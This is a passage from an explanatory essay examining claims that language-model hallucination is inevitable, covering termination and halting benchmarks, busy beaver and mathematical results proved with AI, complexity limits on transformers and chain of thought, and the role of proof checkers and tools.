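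The team also warned that real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every one that runs for ever. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, without extended reasoning, on several kinds of question about C programs. On 100 questions about termination, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly classified 98.5% of the terminating programs and 89% of the non-terminating ones. If it were as accurate on software with 1,000 terminating programs for every non-terminating one, it would raise about 17 false alarms for every correct one.

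Claude Opus 4.7 recognised only 70% of the non-terminating programs with more than 100 lines, though the test included few of these. Mistral Large 3 was right about every terminating program but only 47.5% of the non-terminating ones, so it often just gave the more common answer, that the program terminates.

One of the programs that Mistral Large 3 got wrong picks a non-negative whole number x and keeps subtracting 2 until x is 0. If x is odd, it goes from 1 to the largest number the variable can hold, 4,294,967,295, because the variable cannot be negative. That number is also odd, so x never reaches 0. The model noticed that x would wrap round but concluded that it must eventually reach 0. This is an ordinary reasoning mistake that can be corrected in two lines. Bayer and colleagues had a language model classify 1,069 cases in which models missed a fault of any kind. It judged that the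 models had overlooked the case that triggers the fault in 44% of them, and had found the fault but explained it away in 27%.

Models have also become good at telling whether two programs are equivalent, a related undecidable question. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), five models answered 906 of 1,000 such questions correctly, though their proofs varied much more than their answers.

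| Model | Correct decisions out of 200 | Accepted proofs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 200 | 188 |
| Opus-5.5 | 182 | 109 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 157 | 81 |

Some newer models therefore still show the gap between verdicts and witnesses that Sultan and colleagues found in their test, but GPT-6.1-Sol shows almost none on this task.

### Why ordinary loops are manageable

A programmer who writes a loop usually has some reason to think it will stop. In the simplest case, a counter goes down at every step and the loop ends when it reaches zero. Computer scientists use the term "ranking function" for a quantity that must keep falling but cannot fall for ever, and finding one proves that the loop terminates.

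Some loops need a slightly cleverer argument to prove that they end. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs while x is above 0, and at each step subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x takes the values 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2, and the loop ends. Although x goes up at first, y keeps growing, and once y is positive x falls at every step. The same argument works for any starting values, as long as the numbers do not become too large for the computer to store.

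Li and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes a ranking function and a separate program checks it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs, 22 more than the newer version of PROTON that won the termination category in 2026. At least one of the two systems succeeded on 346 of the programs. All 358 programs terminate, so this test does not measure how well the system handles infinite loops.

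For many C programs, the obstacle to deciding termination is the number of possible states, not undecidability. A program whose only memory is ten 32-bit variables has 2³²⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁶. Because that number is finite, one could in principle decide whether the program terminates by examining every state, but nobody could do so in practice. A ranking function is useful because it can prove termination without this search.

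Sultan and colleagues point out that language models still do worse than specialised programs on some decidable problems, such as planning puzzles and finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. They suggest this may be because many of those problems are artificially generated, whereas SV-COMP's programs are closer to what programmers write. If so, a model's accuracy depends more on where the questions come from than on whether the whole class of questions is decidable.

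### Programs that a benchmark leaves out

A model's answer can be marked only if the correct answer is known. Every SV-COMP program comes with an expected verdict, so a person or tool has already settled whether it terminates. The programs in the Python test also came from collections with known answers. These benchmarks therefore cannot include the hardest questions, such as whether the six-state Antihydra machine halts.

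*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes Antihydra's behaviour with simple rules. In effect, Antihydra tracks two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4.

- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, a goes down by 1 and b becomes 3(b + 1)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The first few pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). If b is odd about half the time, a rises by 1 every two steps on average, and the machine will probably never halt. So "it runs for ever" is a sensible answer, but nobody can mark it right or wrong without a proof.

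Leaving out questions whose answers are unknown can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 programs and people know the answers for 950 of them. A model that answers 98% of those 950 correctly and guesses on the other 50 would get 956 right on average, or 95.6%. Its benchmark score would be 98%, and the difference would be larger if more answers were unknown.

These results are weak evidence about all short programs, many of which nobody would write, but better evidence about the questions programmers ask, because a programmer's loop usually has a reason to stop that a person could find. The tests show that good models are usually right about whether small, self-contained programs of this kind terminate, even though the class is undecidable. There is much less evidence about large codebases with many threads, and models' accuracy declines as programs get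 longer, which is a reason for caution.

### Halting questions that nobody had answered

Researchers can also test AI systems on questions without known answers, if the systems have to provide proofs that a computer can check. Those working on the busy beaver problem keep lists of machines whose behaviour is unresolved, so they can count the ones that AI has settled.

In March 2026 Jason Yuen used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that 140 programs run for ever, according to BusyBeaverWiki. The programs were the last unresolved of their size in Fractran, a language in which a program is a list of fractions. Claude also found a slightly larger program whose behaviour is still unknown. In October, a contributor to bbchallenge, the online collaboration on busy beavers, shared proofs for 22 of the 59 unresolved Turing machines with two states and five symbols, produced with help from GPT-6 and the theorem-proving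 system Aristotle. A second proof checker confirmed all 22 in November, leaving 37 machines unresolved.

Six-state machines have been harder. Dos Santos and colleagues ran a system based on Google's Gemini models on 1,094 of them. It simulated each machine, looked for arithmetic rules like Antihydra's and tried to prove that the rules describe the machine exactly. It succeeded for 11 machines that nobody had analysed before. The halting question for each of these is now a question about a sequence of numbers, but the system could not answer it for any of them.

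These lists were chosen in the opposite way to SV-COMP's programs, since they contain only programs that earlier methods failed to settle. AI settled all the questions on one list, 37% of those on another and none of the 11 that it translated into arithmetic. All three lists consist of halting questions, so the undecidability of halting cannot explain why the results differ so much.

### Open problems in mathematics

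Mathematics is a second example. One can state most of it in a formal language called first-order logic, and whether a first-order statement follows from given axioms is an undecidable kind of question. Yet in 2026 AI systems helped prove several famous conjectures.

In September, mathematicians at OpenAI used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Terence Tao announced three more results, all with proofs in the proof checker Lean (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

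| Result | Who proved it | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, with no outside force | Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy use of AI | Readable paper and Lean |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI | Rougher paper and Lean |
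| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with an internal AI model | Lean only |

Tao says mathematicians had expected that the strategy used for the Navier–Stokes equations might work. The strategy is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution exists close to it. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is enormous, and mathematicians are still working out how it proceeds.

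None of this conflicts with undecidability, which does not imply that every program must search blindly through all possible proofs. Such a search would take far too long, since an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, but the AI systems evidently found proofs with much less searching.

The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis also settles a halting question. Dos Santos and colleagues mention that one can build a Turing machine that runs for ever if and only if the ordinary Riemann hypothesis is true. The ordinary hypothesis is a special case of the generalised one, so we now know this machine never halts. Nobody could have marked a model's answer about the machine before the proof in 2026.

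We can't infer from these successes how often AI systems fail on open problems, because people mostly announce the problems that they solve. But the successes do show that an AI system can solve a question that belongs to an undecidable class, even one that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century.

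## Do limits on computing time give a stronger argument?

The theorems about halting hold even for programs with unlimited time and memory, but a deployed model must answer within a limited number of steps. Some arguments for inevitable hallucination therefore start from limits on computing time. They concern questions that a program could answer correctly given enough time, so they might apply to much more ordinary tasks than halting.

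### Diagonalisation with a clock

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that programs can solve more problems if they are allowed somewhat more time, a result known as the time hierarchy theorem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran point out in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) that without such a theorem, we could not rule out that a single time limit is enough for every solvable problem.

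The proof resembles the contrarian argument about halting, but with a time limit. The input is the text of a program p followed by any number of blank spaces, n characters in all. The question is whether p, given this input, outputs "no" within n³ steps. A program can always answer this by running p on the input for at most n³ steps, which takes only slightly more than n³ steps.

Suppose that a program q answers all these questions and takes at most 1,000n² steps. We give it its own text, followed by enough spaces to make n larger than 1,000, so that q finishes before the clock runs out. The correct answer is then the opposite of whatever q outputs, so q is wrong, and it is also wrong for every larger number of spaces.

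Every program q whose running time grows no faster than n² gets at least one question in this class wrong, although a slower program answers them all correctly. One can also define the class without mentioning any particular model. But the question that q is certain to get wrong contains q's own text, as in the halting proof. For a model with a trillion parameters, that text is again about two terabytes long.

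### Problems that are said to defeat every existing model

For certain more natural problems, we know or suspect that every method of solving them is slow. Xu and colleagues use such problems to identify tasks on which existing models, which all run in polynomial time, must hallucinate.

| Problem | Task | Time needed | Assumes P ≠ NP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing strings | Write out every string of n characters over two letters | At least 2ⁿ | No |
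| Presburger arithmetic | Decide whether a statement about addition is provable | At least 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ, for some c > 0 | No |
| Subset sum | Decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target | More than polynomial | Yes |
| Satisfiability | Decide whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true | More than polynomial | Yes |
| Propositional entailment | Decide whether one formula follows from another | More than polynomial | Yes |

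P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, finding out whether some of the numbers 3, 8, 15 and 21 add up to 26 may take some searching, but anyone can check that 3 + 8 + 15 = 26. Subset sum and satisfiability are among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time method for either would give one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe there is no such method, but nobody has proved it. The last row of the table depends on the same assumption.

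The argument from listing strings needs no assumption, but only because the answer is so long. A person who knows exactly how to write the list would also run out of time. Presburger arithmetic is a better example because each answer is a single word. But the lower bound applies only to the hardest statements of each length, and its size depends heavily on the constant c. If c were 0.01, the bound would be 4 steps for a statement of 100 characters and 2¹⁰²⁴ steps for one of 1,000 characters.

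The entries that assume P ≠ NP have a similar weakness. If the assumption is true, every polynomial-time program fails on some formulas, but it does not follow that these formulas are short or common.

### Listing strings of a's and b's

Xu and colleagues tested the first row of the table on five models from 2023 and 2024. They asked each model to list every string of m characters made from the letters a and b, and then from a, b and c. Each model had three attempts and passed if at least one list was correct. A correct list could repeat strings but had to include all the right ones and no wrong ones. They told the models to answer directly, not with a script.

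| Model | Largest m with two letters | Largest m with three letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5 |

With a two-letter alphabet, every model had failed by m = 7, where the correct answer is 128 strings, or 896 characters. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the models failed on such short answers, but considered the results consistent with the theory.

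The theory does not explain failures at this size. Although 2ᵐ eventually exceeds any polynomial in m, it is still smaller than m³ when m is 7. The models also had enough room for the list. Even if every character and separator took a whole token, the list would need about 1,000 tokens, and the smallest context window in the test was 4,096. Even the list for m = 13 would fit into GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens.

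GPT-4 Turbo also correctly listed the 243 strings for three letters and m = 5, a total of 1,215 characters, which is longer than the list it failed on. It then failed at the same task with x, y and z instead of a, b and c, which takes the same amount of computation.

Ordinary mistakes are a more likely explanation. If a model had a 3% chance of a mistake at each string, it would complete a list of 8 strings correctly 78% of the time, but a list of 128 only 2% of the time. This doesn't depend on the number of strings growing exponentially, since a list of 128 names would be just as difficult for such a model.

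Newer models can produce longer lists. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *PEA*, asked GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 for every possible order of a few three-character strings. All three models listed all 120 orders of five strings, a total of 1,800 characters, in each of three trials. Of the 720 orders of six strings, GPT-4o listed 85% on average, o1-mini 34% and o1 14%. With seven strings there are 5,040 orders, and the models listed less than 1% of them and explained how to generate the list instead. Such an explanation is probably more useful to most people than 5,040 lines of text, but the prompt in the earlier experiment had ruled it out.

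*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps a model can carry out in one turn when each step involves looking something up and combining it with earlier results. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that could not reason at length before answering managed only a few. All these models run in polynomial time, so the large differences between them again suggest that reliability is the main obstacle at these lengths.

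### Can a model do more than N²d operations?

Sikka and Sikka base their argument on how much arithmetic a model performs. A language model represents each token as a list of d numbers, called a vector, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. For a prompt of N tokens, attention takes about N²d operations, however hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more operations than this.

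N²d can be far too low an estimate of the number of operations. The paper itself reports that Llama-3.2-3B performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. The model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so N²d is less than 900,000, about 120,000 times too small. On short prompts, nearly all the work comes from multiplying the vectors by the model's three billion parameters. Attention accounts for most of the work only when prompts are very long.

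Their examples have problems too. The usual method for multiplying two n by n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications, and Sikka and Sikka argue that this exceeds the limit when n is large. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, which together have 2n² entries, so its length N is at least 2n². N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. For n = 100, the task takes about a million multiplications, and N² is at least 400 million.

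They say that the model will fail once n exceeds the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the two matrices would have 20 billion entries between them, far too many for any prompt. The size of the vocabulary also has nothing to do with how many multiplications a model can perform.

Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, so the list soon becomes too long to write out as k grows. Sikka and Sikka say that the same limit applies to counting the strings, but the count is nᵏ. For five-letter strings from an alphabet of 26, it is 26⁵ = 11,881,376, which takes four multiplications to calculate.

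They also argue that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) cannot check each other's work, because checking an answer is often harder than finding it. In their example, one agent claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities, and another must check the claim by comparing that route with all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. This assumes that the second agent cannot use a faster method, but a standard one, which builds up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities, needs only about 400 million steps. Checking is also no harder than solving in this example, because an agent that can find the shortest route can compare its length with that of the claimed one.

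One method for solving a problem can be slow when another is fast. Xu and colleagues mention the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A program that works backwards from the definition calls itself tens of billions of times to find the 50th number, but one that starts from the beginning needs only 48 additions. Sikka and Sikka state a theorem that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N. As proof they cite the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more than a given amount of time, but not that these particular tasks do. Matrix multiplication, for example, can be done in fewer than n³ steps, using methods known since 1969.

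Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly, even though a correct answer is never a hallucination in the formal sense of the word.

The most serious problem is that N²d measures the computation in a single pass through the model, which produces one token. Sikka and Sikka mention that each token requires its own calculation, but they compare the computation needed for the whole task with that of one pass. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning makes 100,000 passes. Even if it stores earlier results to avoid repeating work, the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the total length. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, attention over the prompt and reasoning together takes about 10,000 times as many operations as attention over the prompt alone.

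### What a single pass cannot do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all positions at once, so the number of layers limits how many operations a single pass can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires finding John's mother and then looking up her profession. The paper proves that a single attention layer cannot always do this if the lists are long enough.

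The proof uses an example with three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to work out the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send one name, but Faye does not know whose profession matters, so she has to send everyone's. If there are n people and n possible professions, her message takes n log₂ n bits.

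In a single layer, the part of the prompt about professions can contribute at most H(d + 1)p bits to the answer, where H is the number of attention units working side by side, d is the number of values each one outputs, and p is the number of bits per value. For a list of n people, the layer gets some questions wrong if n log₂ n is larger than this limit. With 96 units, 128 values and 16 bits, the limit is 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of more than about 14,350 people. For random lists of 20,000 people, the guaranteed error rate is about 10%.

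Real models have many layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not work for more than one. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), which Peng later wrote with Lijie Chen and Hongxun Wu, proves a version for several layers. With L layers, the theorem applies to a chain of L functions if Hdp is at most n to the power of 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n measures the size of the problem. For two layers and the same numbers as before, n would have to be more than 10¹³⁰⁰. The theorem is an advance in complexity theory because it needs no unproved assumptions, but it does not explain mistakes on prompts that anyone could write.

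A broader limit applies to any fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that, under realistic assumptions about precision, a transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that simple circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. Most researchers expect that TC⁰ leaves out some quite easy problems, such as whether a series of one-way flights connects two cities. Peng and colleagues give a similar argument, based on memory, that assumes an unproved conjecture. They call such results "mere warnings" because the results only apply to inputs above some unknown size.

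### What intermediate steps add

A model can write down intermediate results and use them in later passes instead of answering in a single pass. This is called chain of thought. For example, a model asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father can first write that his father was Nicolas Chopin, and then only has to look up Nicolas's birthday, 15 April 1771. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that this helps in general because the number of operations a model can perform one after another is limited by its layers if it answers at once, but rises to T if it takes T intermediate steps.

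Peng and colleagues also proved a limit on chain of thought for a single layer. To apply a long series of functions, the layer needs a number of steps that grows with the size of the functions. But the number of functions in their proof grows at the same rate, so the result means only that the layer cannot use many fewer steps than there are functions. A person would also write down about one result per function.

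Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers with enough intermediate steps can compute anything a Turing machine can. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how such proofs work. Each new token records one step of the machine, including what it writes and which way it moves. The difficult part is working out which symbol the machine reads next, because the model has no tape. The model adds up the moves so far to find the machine's position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then. For example, if the machine has moved right, right and left, it is one place to the right of where it started. It was last there at its second step, so it now reads the symbol it wrote then.

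The proof by Pérez and colleagues used an idealised kind of attention and numbers of unlimited precision. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin proved the same result in 2026 using the kind of attention real models use, and numbers whose length grows only slowly as the text gets longer.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much a given number of chain-of-thought steps adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of length n.

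| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, which probably excludes the flights problem |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

They also proved that a transformer with t intermediate steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and that a Turing machine can imitate such a transformer in roughly t² + n² steps. So writing down intermediate results removes the N²d limit, but a polynomial number of them does not turn a model into an exponential-time machine.

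In November 2026 Le and colleagues proved a hierarchy theorem for intermediate steps. For example, models can solve some problems with n²·⁰¹ steps that they cannot solve with about n². The proof combines the time hierarchy theorem for Turing machines with the results of Merrill and Sabharwal, because applying diagonalisation directly would require one transformer to read a description of another and imitate it, and there is no obvious way to do that. That combination alone gives only a very rough hierarchy, in which models can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t.

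They made the hierarchy finer by adding filler symbols to the questions. Suppose that n¹·⁵ steps were no more powerful than n steps. If a problem needs n² steps, we can add enough filler to each question that n² is only the 1.5th power of the new length. By assumption, a model can then solve the longer question in a number of steps proportional to its length. A model that receives the original question can add the filler itself and use this faster method, so n² steps would be no more powerful than n¹·⁵. Repeating the argument extends this to n³, n⁵ and finally n⁹, which contradicts the rough hierarchy.

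These theorems are about what some transformer could do with suitable parameters. Training may not produce those parameters, and a trained model can still make mistakes. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

### Are the budgets large enough?

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, overcome the limit. One reason they give is that these models still use the same basic operation. This is true but does not support their conclusion, because many small operations can add up to a large computation. Someone who can only multiply single digits in their head can multiply much longer numbers on paper.

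Their other reason, which is a better one, is that the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. They cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Nevertheless, a system of language models has solved the puzzle with twenty disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), each model call handled one move. The system discarded answers that seemed unreliable and kept sampling until one move led the others by a fixed number of votes. Without this correction, a system that got one move in a thousand wrong would have a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without an error and practically no chance of completing a million.

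The twenty-disk solution does not completely refute Sikka and Sikka, who accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone. The number of moves also still grows exponentially with the number of disks. Forty disks need about a trillion moves, which would take 35 years at a thousand moves per second. But the solution shows that failure on a long task may come from accumulated mistakes, and that one can correct these without changing how many steps the task needs.

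For many tasks, a model can write a program instead of doing the work itself. Wang, Weng and colleagues compared the two approaches on satisfiability, a number game and two planning puzzles. The model wrote one program for each kind of task, and the researchers ran it on every question with a 30-second limit.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4o, direct | o1, direct | GPT-4o's program | o1's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
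| Satisfiability | 199 | 1 | 123 | 199 | 199 |
| Make 24 from four numbers | 100 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrange blocks in the cheapest way | 500 | 94 | 324 | 500 | 500 |
| Deliver packages | 285 | 28 | 163 | 78 | 285 |

The satisfiability questions came from the two types of formula for which the problem is as hard as anything in NP. But the formulas were small, so a program that tried every combination solved each one in about a tenth of a second. So neither the P ≠ NP assumption nor any shortage of computing time explains why GPT-4o did so badly when it answered directly.

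The delivery puzzles in the last row require a larger search. GPT-4o's program tried too many possibilities and ran out of time on 207 of the 285 puzzles, whereas o1's program skipped unpromising possibilities and solved all 285. In an example from *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), a model looking for a 13-letter word wrote a program to go through all of the roughly 140 trillion combinations of ten letters, and the program ran out of memory. A computer is much faster and more reliable than a chain of thought, but it also cannot complete an exponential search once the problem is large enough.

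Some tasks therefore need more computation than any fixed budget allows. A model can still avoid errors on them by abstaining when its budget runs out. If a correct method exists, a large enough budget will cover any given question, which is not true of the halting problem. A model can sometimes also work out in advance that a task is too large. If someone asks for every string of 100 a's and b's, it can calculate that there are about 10³⁰ of them and offer a short program that generates them instead. It would be wrong only if it presented part of the list as complete.

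## Can checkers, tools or people escape the limit?

An error does little harm if someone catches it in time. A model can review its own answers, look facts up, run a program or pass its work to a person. Some researchers who call hallucination inevitable also argue that these remedies cannot fully work.

### Models that check themselves

Xu and colleagues state as Corollary 1 that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. If a model could prevent its own errors, then for every computable truth it would reach a stage of training at which it made none, and Theorem 3 rules that out. They conclude that chain of thought cannot eliminate hallucination, and that combining several models cannot either, because the combination is in effect a single larger model.

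A model that drafts an answer, reviews it and outputs a corrected version does not escape the diagonal construction, because it still computes a total function and the construction works for any such function. The construction then contradicts the corrected answers instead of the drafts. Suppose a model makes a slip in one long addition out of ten, but a review by the school method catches every slip, so the model never outputs a wrong sum. Corollary 1 still applies to it, but only because there is a formal world in which its correct sums count as wrong. So the corollary does not show that any errors remain on a given subject. By contrast, a model that must answer every halting question gets infinitely many wrong, however often it reviews its answers.

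### A proof for every stage

Banerjee and colleagues divide a model's work into five stages: collecting training data, retrieving facts, working out what the user means, generating text, and checking the result. They say each stage has "a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations" and give a proof for each, but the proofs are about what is true, verifiable or decidable, and none calculates a probability.

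In their proof about training data, Banerjee and colleagues try to show that no collection contains every true fact. This is right for finite collections, since there are infinitely many true sums. They consider a model that outputs the sentence "There are true facts beyond those in my training data". If the sentence is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they argue, nothing in the data can verify it, so they still count it as a hallucination. But nothing forces a model to output the sentence, and a true statement is never a hallucination in the formal sense. Data can also verify facts that they do not contain. For example, the entry "Ann is 40 and Bob is 30" establishes that Ann is older than Bob.

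For retrieval, they treat the model as a program that accepts or rejects strings, and ask whether it accepts only the correct one. They try to prove this undecidable from the acceptance problem, which asks whether a given program accepts a given string. Their proof confuses "accepts" with "accepts only". A program that accepts every string accepts "cat", but their method gives the wrong answer because the program also accepts other strings. They could repair the proof by first changing the program to reject every string other than "cat", a technique they use at the end of the paper. The question is therefore undecidable, but it concerns what arbitrary programs do. A program can find a fact in a finite collection by checking the entries one by one.

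The proof about users' intentions uses the same set of programs and strings under a new name. It has no connection with the accompanying example, in which a user asks what "lead" means, thinking of leadership rather than the metal. That question leaves out information, and a model can ask which meaning the user intends.

A transformer with no length limit can imitate any Turing machine, so no program can determine for every such model and prompt whether the model will stop. Banerjee and colleagues infer from this that a model cannot know what it will generate, and therefore that it can generate anything, including something false. But a model that cannot know what it will generate may still be limited in what it can generate. For example, a program can read the text of any other program, run it, and print "It stopped" if it stops. No general method can predict whether this program will print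 anything, but it never prints anything false. A deployed model has a length limit, so running a copy with the same random numbers shows what it will generate.

The paper illustrates all five stages with a request to three chatbots: write a five-word sentence, put "Exactly five more words left" before it, put "Exactly ten more words left" before that, and continue for as long as possible. The expected answer has no beginning, so neither a chatbot nor a person could write it out, but someone could still describe the pattern and explain why it never ends.

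In their proof about fact-checking, Banerjee and colleagues assume that the checker can consult an ideal model, which always gives the perfect answer. The checker edits the first model's answer until it matches. They argue that if some fixed number of rounds of editing were always enough, one could decide the acceptance problem. But a checker that has the perfect answer can output it in the first round. To correct one of their examples of an error, that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1959, it would only have to change one digit. They also allow the first model to be any program, including one that runs for ever, and assume that a match shows that this program has stopped. But a checker that copies the ideal answer gets a match whether or not the program has stopped. In practice, nobody can build such a checker because nobody has an ideal model.

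### From "no general method" to a probability

Even if the proofs were repaired, the probabilities would not follow from them. Undecidability is a property of an infinite class of questions, so it does not determine how likely a particular system is to err on the questions it receives. A program that looks up capital cities in a correct table has no chance of error at the lookup stage, even though many other questions about programs and strings are undecidable.

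Random word choice is a simpler reason to expect a non-zero probability of error. A chatbot that chooses its words at random usually gives every next word at least a tiny probability, so any false sentence within its length limit has some chance of appearing. This does not depend on the halting problem, and a developer can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word. The model then gives the same answer to a question every time, so its probability of error on that question is either 0 or 1.

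A non-zero probability can also be negligible. If each of the five stages went wrong once in a billion questions, the errors would affect at most five answers in a billion.

### Checking a proof instead of an answer

Without an ideal model, no checking program can tell, for every halting question, whether a model's "yes" or "no" is right. Bastounis and colleagues proved a similar result about choosing the faster treatment. The task changes if the model has to supply a proof with its answer.

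A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check the list line by line and will always finish. No program can decide which statements have proofs, but the checker only has to check the proof the model has supplied.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of 500 attempts all failing would be less than 1%. A system that answers only when it has a valid proof, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", is sound as long as the axioms are true, but it must abstain on some questions.

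Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see if it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem restated the expected results of 239 such tests as mathematical properties. Claude then proved that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. Testing cannot cover all of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

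The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length in the title. People did not have to read all those lines to find out whether the proofs were valid, because the proof checker Rocq did this. (Rocq is the new name of Coq, which verified the fifth busy beaver value.)

Whether a program can ever crash is undecidable in general, by Rice's theorem, though the limits on input and memory make these particular questions decidable in principle. The libraries' programmers had tried to prevent crashes, so, as with ordinary loops, there was usually a reason the code would not crash, which Claude could look for. Where the programmers had made a mistake, Claude patched the bug. It found no proof for some targets.

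Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write an even more demanding proof, the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and people needed months to verify it. A computer can now check the proof that a program searching for a counterexample to the theorem never stops.

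Errors can still get in through the parts of a verification that have to be trusted. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists the definitions, the mathematical model of the machine, and the proof checker itself. If the model of Linux in the library project is wrong, a valid proof may not describe what happens on a real computer. Working with compiled code reduces the problem because one no longer has to trust the compiler. Keles also recommends stating which properties have been proved instead of calling the whole program verified, since a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer.

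Some software has no precise definition of correctness. Keles gives the example of a user interface, which depends partly on taste. A proof checker also cannot establish from mathematical axioms what a court ruled last year or whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, so a system needs records for such facts.

### What do tools add?

Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about external knowledge than about self-checking. They write that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to a model that uses databases, search engines or calculators, because such a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. They think this could be an effective remedy but leave open how well it would work at scale.

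Whether they are right depends on the tool. A calculator is a program, and so is a search through a fixed database. Replacing every call to such a tool with the tool's own code gives one larger program. If the tool always finishes or has a time limit, this program computes a total function, so Theorem 3 applies to it. The model and its calculator together must therefore get some computable function wrong, although that function is not addition.

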